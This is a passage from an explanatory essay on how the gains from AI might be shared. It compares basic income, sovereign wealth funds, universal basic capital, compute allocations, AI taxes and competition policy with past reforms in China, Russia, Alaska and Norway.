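Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support people who do not work. By Carvalho's own figures, poverty among older Americans fell from 30 to 13 percent between 1967 and 2000, and he cites a study that attributes the whole decline to higher Social Security benefits. He also considers it politically impossible to dismantle the welfare state, even though he thinks it is unaffordable in its present form. Pensioners have no economic leverage, but they vote, and younger voters expect to be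 old one day. *How to Count AIs* likewise points out that people will keep the right to vote and to regulate AI.

This reply is strong for countries where elections work. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. The resource curse is therefore a better guide to how AI could affect countries with weak institutions than to how it will affect Norway. But elections do not give everyone equal influence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research finding that US policy follows the preferences of economic elites and organized interests more closely than those of average citizens, and they expect AI companies to gain influence over the information voters see.

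Money is the greater difficulty, because pensions now depend heavily on wage taxes. If wages shrink, governments will have to raise more from companies and capital just as more people need support. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching this share as a sign of the curse, since oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Countries that mostly use foreign AI would find it harder to raise the money. Carvalho expects AI companies to avoid tax by moving profits to low-tax countries, so a government in Hanoi or Paris could lose income tax as workers lost their jobs and collect little from the companies whose AI replaced them.

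### How fast institutions change

Kapoor and two colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will determine how quickly society feels the effects. A model may speed up the discovery of a drug, for example, but clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent powers. All three researchers regard existing institutions as an important source of stability, but think they need serious reform.

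If they are right, the formula for the intelligence curse would change gradually. Governments would rely on wage taxes for years while they worked out how to tax AI profits, and voters could react to job losses before companies had automated most of the economy. The speed of change mattered in the earlier reforms too. Russia privatized most of its industry within two years, before small shareholders had real protection, while China tested household farming in poor regions first.

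Drago and Laine published their position as a set of working assumptions to launch a research organization, and parts of it could prove wrong. Organizations that adapt slowly are open to competition from new companies that have used AI from the start, just as China's state factories were open to competition from rural workshops. Drago and Laine expect this competition to force even managers who would rather keep their staff to adopt AI.

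Slow change also gives early winners time to protect their position, as Hellman found in the post-communist countries. Carvalho expects governments that want to stay ahead of rivals to exempt AI companies from some rules on land use, energy and data. A company that has built its business on such an exemption has a strong reason to resist any law that would end it, and the money to do so.

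## What would an equal first allocation look like for AI?

China divided farmland by headcount and Russia gave every citizen the same voucher, but only the Chinese division left most families with a lasting asset. Anyone who wants to divide the gains from AI must also decide what to hand out, whether people may sell it, who controls it and who can take it back. Politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to do this in 2026, but Congress had enacted none by the end of August.

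### How much control citizens would get

Trammell and Ho order the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. Philanthropy gives none, because the payments depend on the owners' goodwill. A basic income gives a little, since citizens can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives citizens the votes and dividends directly.

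As an extreme option, Trammell and Ho imagine equipment that each citizen owns and can switch off remotely. They admit that this might sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks. But it would give people something like the power Chinese and Vietnamese farmers had to withhold their effort from the collective's fields.

Their ordering leaves aside how the state raises the money, so it does not cover taxes, and it also omits shares of compute and competition policy. The table adds these:

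| Proposal | Who holds the asset | Can the holder sell it? | Who votes | Who could take it back | What people get | Nearest reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash income | Existing owners | – | Existing owners | A later legislature | Regular payments | China's rural pensions |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Depends on the law | Officials | A later legislature | Payments or public services | China's state-owned firms |
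| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Often not at first | Citizens or fund managers | The state, with difficulty | Dividends and any rise in price | Russia's vouchers |
| Shares of compute | Data-centre owners, with use rights for citizens | Depends on the rules | Existing owners | The owner or the state | Cheap computing | China's use rights |
| Taxes on AI profits | Existing owners | – | Existing owners | A later legislature | Whatever the state buys with the money | Farm taxes and quotas |
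| Competition policy | Existing owners and new firms | – | Existing owners | Regulators and courts | Lower prices | India's end of licensing |

Giving people capital is not obviously better than giving them cash. With cash, they could buy bonds, voting shares or a family farm, or they could rely on the next payment and buy nothing. Trammell and Ho see a case for capital if people would save too little, if concentrated ownership would give the rich too much political power, or if the state can invest more cheaply than millions of small owners. Russia's experience best supports the second reason, because the bankers who acquired its companies later financed a president's campaign.

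### Cash payments and the taxes behind them

Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, about twelve times what Nvidia earns annually at its current rate. A basic income on this scale would therefore need a much broader tax base than the profits of the leading AI companies.

In June 2026 Amodei suggested that, if AI permanently reduces demand for labour, taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for long-term income support. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income only for a scenario of unprecedented unemployment, for which Anthropic says it is less certain about the right answers.

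Brookings, a Washington think tank, also describes proposals to tax tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure use. Unlike a profits tax, a token tax would collect money even from companies running at a loss, much as farmers owed a fixed quota even after a bad harvest. Customers would probably pay part of the tax through higher prices.

A legislature that grants a payment can also cut it, just as China's government abolished its premium for above-quota grain. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, fear that by the time people need large payments, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid the taxes that would fund them. They want governments to spread income-earning assets and skills before that happens. A basic income could do this too, if it came early enough for people to invest some of it.

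Huang and Manning also criticize the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to give away part of their profits if they capture too large a share of the economy. The pledge would let owners keep what they earn now and give the public part of any growth, much as China's dual-track system protected existing claims. But the Chinese state enforced the dual track, whereas a company could abandon a voluntary pledge just when it became expensive.

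### What a 10 percent stake would pay

Suppose a public fund owned 10 percent of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as struggling to become profitable, so assume that they pay no dividends and all the fund's income comes from Nvidia. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year and pays annual dividends of $1 a share on about 24 billion shares.

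| Yearly income from the fund per US adult | Today | With profits ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends only | $9 | $90 |
| Dividends and the fund's share of buybacks | $42 | $420 |
| 10 percent of the whole profit | $97 | $970 |

The first row shows what the fund would receive if it never sold a share. To receive the amount in the second row, it would have to sell Nvidia enough shares during buybacks to keep its stake at 10 percent. The third row shows the most the fund could pay out if Nvidia kept nothing for investment. A tax of a tenth of the company's remaining profit would raise the same $97 per adult in cash, whether or not Nvidia declared a dividend.

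The example assumes that Nvidia keeps paying out the same share of its profit. Ten times that profit would be $2.6 trillion a year, and its current sales depend on a construction boom that may not last. The fund would earn more than the table shows if OpenAI and Anthropic became very profitable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has reportedly suggested a smaller stake, with each leading American AI company giving 5 percent of its equity to a fund modelled on Alaska's (Quartz, 2026). It is unclear whether the other companies would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress. President Donald Trump said in June that he would discuss public stakes with AI companies, but the White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

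### The Sanders bill

The largest American proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of their stock. A company with other lines of business would first have to split off its AI business. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that the bill also covers data centres, computing hardware and advanced robotics, so it would apply to far more companies than just the model developers.

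Under the plan described in the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, each person would receive more than $1,000 a year, based on 5 percent of the fund's value. That would require $350 billion a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Half of Nvidia's current dividends would supply about $12 billion, and half of its profit about $130 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

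The fund could use its votes to demand higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on data centres. The LPE Project, a forum for legal scholars, suggests that a public fund with such a large stake could regularly sell some of its shares and borrow against the rest. This would raise cash sooner, but the public would own less after every sale.

### What Alaska and Norway show

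Alaska created its fund from oil revenue 50 years ago and has paid dividends to residents for decades. The Sanders bill lists the payments per person: $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A family of four received about $13,100 in the best of these years and $4,000 in the worst. Residents do not own shares they can sell, and the state legislature decides how much to pay. Under the Sanders bill, Congress would likewise have to approve the payments.

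Norway taxes oil at 78 percent and saves the proceeds in its sovereign wealth fund. Trammell and Ho note that Norway uses its fund for public services such as schools and hospitals, whereas Alaskans receive cash. Huang and Manning link the fund to Norway's low inequality. But Norway had strong institutions before it had an oil industry, so the fund cannot be the only cause.

Neither the Norwegian nor the Alaskan fund took shares from private owners. The Hoover Institution contrasts them with the Sanders plan, which would transfer corporate equity to public ownership. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are very different from the industries that financed the two funds. Unlike an AI company, an oil field cannot move abroad. Another difference is that both governments invested their oil money in many kinds of companies, so the funds can keep paying when oil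 income falls.

A fund that had to keep its AI shares could not spread its risk in this way. OpenAI's April 2026 proposal avoids this problem because its "Public Wealth Fund" would invest in both AI companies and the broader economy, according to The Decoder. OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

### Who would control the officials

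How much an AI fund benefited citizens would depend on who ran it and who could stop them, as it did with China's farmland and Russia's oil companies.

Under the Sanders bill, the president would appoint seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission would have to publish its votes. These are stronger checks than Chinese farmers had, but if one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write every list. A later Congress could also repeal the rule against selling shares.

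The commission's representatives on company boards would promote worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, even against the company's financial interests. For example, they could oppose mass layoffs, though this might reduce the payments to citizens. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by The Financial Express, worries that a government with a stake will instead care more about its investment than about protecting the public. 鲍 reports in *美国版“AI全民红利”？* that David Sacks, a former White House AI official, has warned that nationalizing AI could lead to mass surveillance, and that a South Korean presidential official has proposed a "citizen dividend" from excess AI profits.

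The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, sees the fund's board seats as a threat to competition. American law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing firms, but the fund's representatives would sit on the boards of rival AI companies and share the same goals. The bill forbids them to coordinate the companies' conduct, though the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

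Governments already hold stakes in technology companies, mostly for industrial or security reasons. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion in unpaid grants into a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, with no board seats or votes. It paid $20.47 a share, and the newsletter *Wind of change* later put the price at about $120. The Congressional Research Service reports that Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026, and that the Chinese state often gains a say in the AI firms it funds. None of these arrangements automatically pays households. Stanford's *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* objects that the current American proposals would also leave the shares with the government.

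### Shares in citizens' own names

A savings account for children is the closest the United States has come to universal basic capital. A 2025 tax law provides $1,000 from the Treasury for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into a fund of US shares, and families generally cannot withdraw it until the child is about 18. If the $1,000 grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 by then.

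Anthropic (2026) wants to make these accounts permanent, open them to young adults and to workers in exposed jobs, and fund them partly with shares in AI companies. The company concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for near-term job losses. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* cites a report that senior Trump administration officials had discussed putting AI shares into the accounts.

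Locking the accounts prevents the quick, cheap sales that undermined Russia's voucher program. It also prevents a family facing eviction from using the money, just as a Chinese family with a hospital bill could not sell its fields. Anthropic would allow withdrawals for retraining or moving to a new job. But many people would need the money during a slump, when the shares were worth least.

A lock would not stop managers from keeping the profits, as they did in Russia. But American shareholders are better protected, at least in listed companies, which publish audited accounts and whose shares have a market price. Shareholders in private companies have a harder time knowing what their shares are worth. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to sell shares to the public in October 2026, according to Cameron.

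Voting power would be harder to spread among citizens than dividends. If 270 million adults shared 10 percent of a company equally, each would hold one vote in 2.7 billion. Almost nobody would study a shareholder resolution for so little influence, so fund managers would probably vote on the citizens' behalf. Citizens could still hold the shares and receive the dividends in their own names, which would make the stakes harder to take back because a government would have to seize property from every voter. But a company's controlling owners could shrink the stakes by issuing new shares to insiders, as some Russian owners did.

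The stakes need not be equal. Huang and Manning suggest that a trucking company could hand over shares in return for approval to run driverless lorries, and that drivers could receive some of those shares. This would compensate drivers who lost their jobs, but their shares would be in the industry that had replaced them.

### Shares of compute

CSIS proposes that companies seeking major federal permits and support for data centres should give part of their capacity to local pools, which entrepreneurs, schools and community colleges could use at below-market rates. CSIS estimates that five companies control about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. It thinks communities have bargaining power because opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in a single quarter of 2025. Huang and Manning suggest treating compute as a public utility, with a basic allocation for every citizen.

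An equal first allocation of computing capacity would resemble the land-use rights of Chinese households. Each household would decide how to use its share and keep what it produced, but someone else would own the data centre. Because chips become obsolete within a few years, the right would have to cover a share of total capacity instead of particular machines. The owner could undermine the right by giving local users slow service or old chips.

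Resale rules would matter a great deal. Suppose a family values its yearly allowance at $20 and a small firm nearby values it at $60. If the family sells its allowance for $40, each side gains $20. Without resale, the family uses the allowance itself and the extra $40 of value is lost. But if people could also sell their future allowances, many would do so before anyone knew what compute would be worth in ten years.

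The best precedent may be Zhejiang, where families rented out their fields and kept their claim to the land. People given an equal share of compute could similarly decide each year whether to rent it out. But if most of them did, the allocation would work much like a small basic income that varied with the price of compute.

### Would companies invest less or leave?

A one-time transfer of existing shares need not discourage investment, because nothing a company builds afterwards would increase what it owes. Investors might still fear a second transfer, like farmers who expect a higher quota after every good harvest. The Sanders bill would also take part of new investment, because whenever a company issued shares, including to employees, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund.

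Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and has 100 shares, each worth $10. It sells 10 new shares for $100 to pay for a data centre, and gives another 10 to the fund. There are now 120 shares, so the company must be worth $1,200 for each to remain worth $10. The $100 data centre must therefore add $200 to the company's value, or the existing shareholders lose money. Companies that could use their own profits or borrow cheaply would avoid this problem, so the arrangement would favour Nvidia over young developers that depend on selling shares.

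The bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax, but these would not stop founders from starting their companies abroad. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service. Once a fund holds the shares, it receives dividends even if the company moves abroad.

A country without large AI companies has none to demand shares from. It could buy shares in foreign companies instead, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does, but a government such as Vietnam's would first have to find the money.

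Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want the state as a shareholder to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses. The Sanders bill bans bailouts, but a government with a large stake could protect the companies in other ways, such as by keeping out foreign models.

### Competition and cheap access

Competition policy would leave ownership unchanged and spread the gains through lower prices. It can also reduce a public fund's income. If competition cut Nvidia's profit in half, its customers would save about $130 billion a year, while a 10 percent fund would lose $13 billion, or about $48 for each American adult. But most of the savings would go first to cloud companies around the world, and would reach households only if those companies competed on price too.

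Supporters of cheap access argue that people can benefit from AI without owning any of it. A shopkeeper could use an open-weight model to keep her accounts, and a patient could use one to understand a diagnosis. No government would have to seize shares or run a fund, and the benefits would reach countries with no AI companies.

India's end of licensing and rural China's family businesses suggest that when access is open, the income people earn from it will be less equal than the access itself. People with savings, customers and useful skills would probably earn the most from cheap AI too.

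Lower prices also help people only in proportion to what they can spend. Suppose a household has two equal earners and spends its whole income of $5,000 a month. It would save $500 a month if all prices fell by 10%, but lose $2,500 a month if one earner lost their job.
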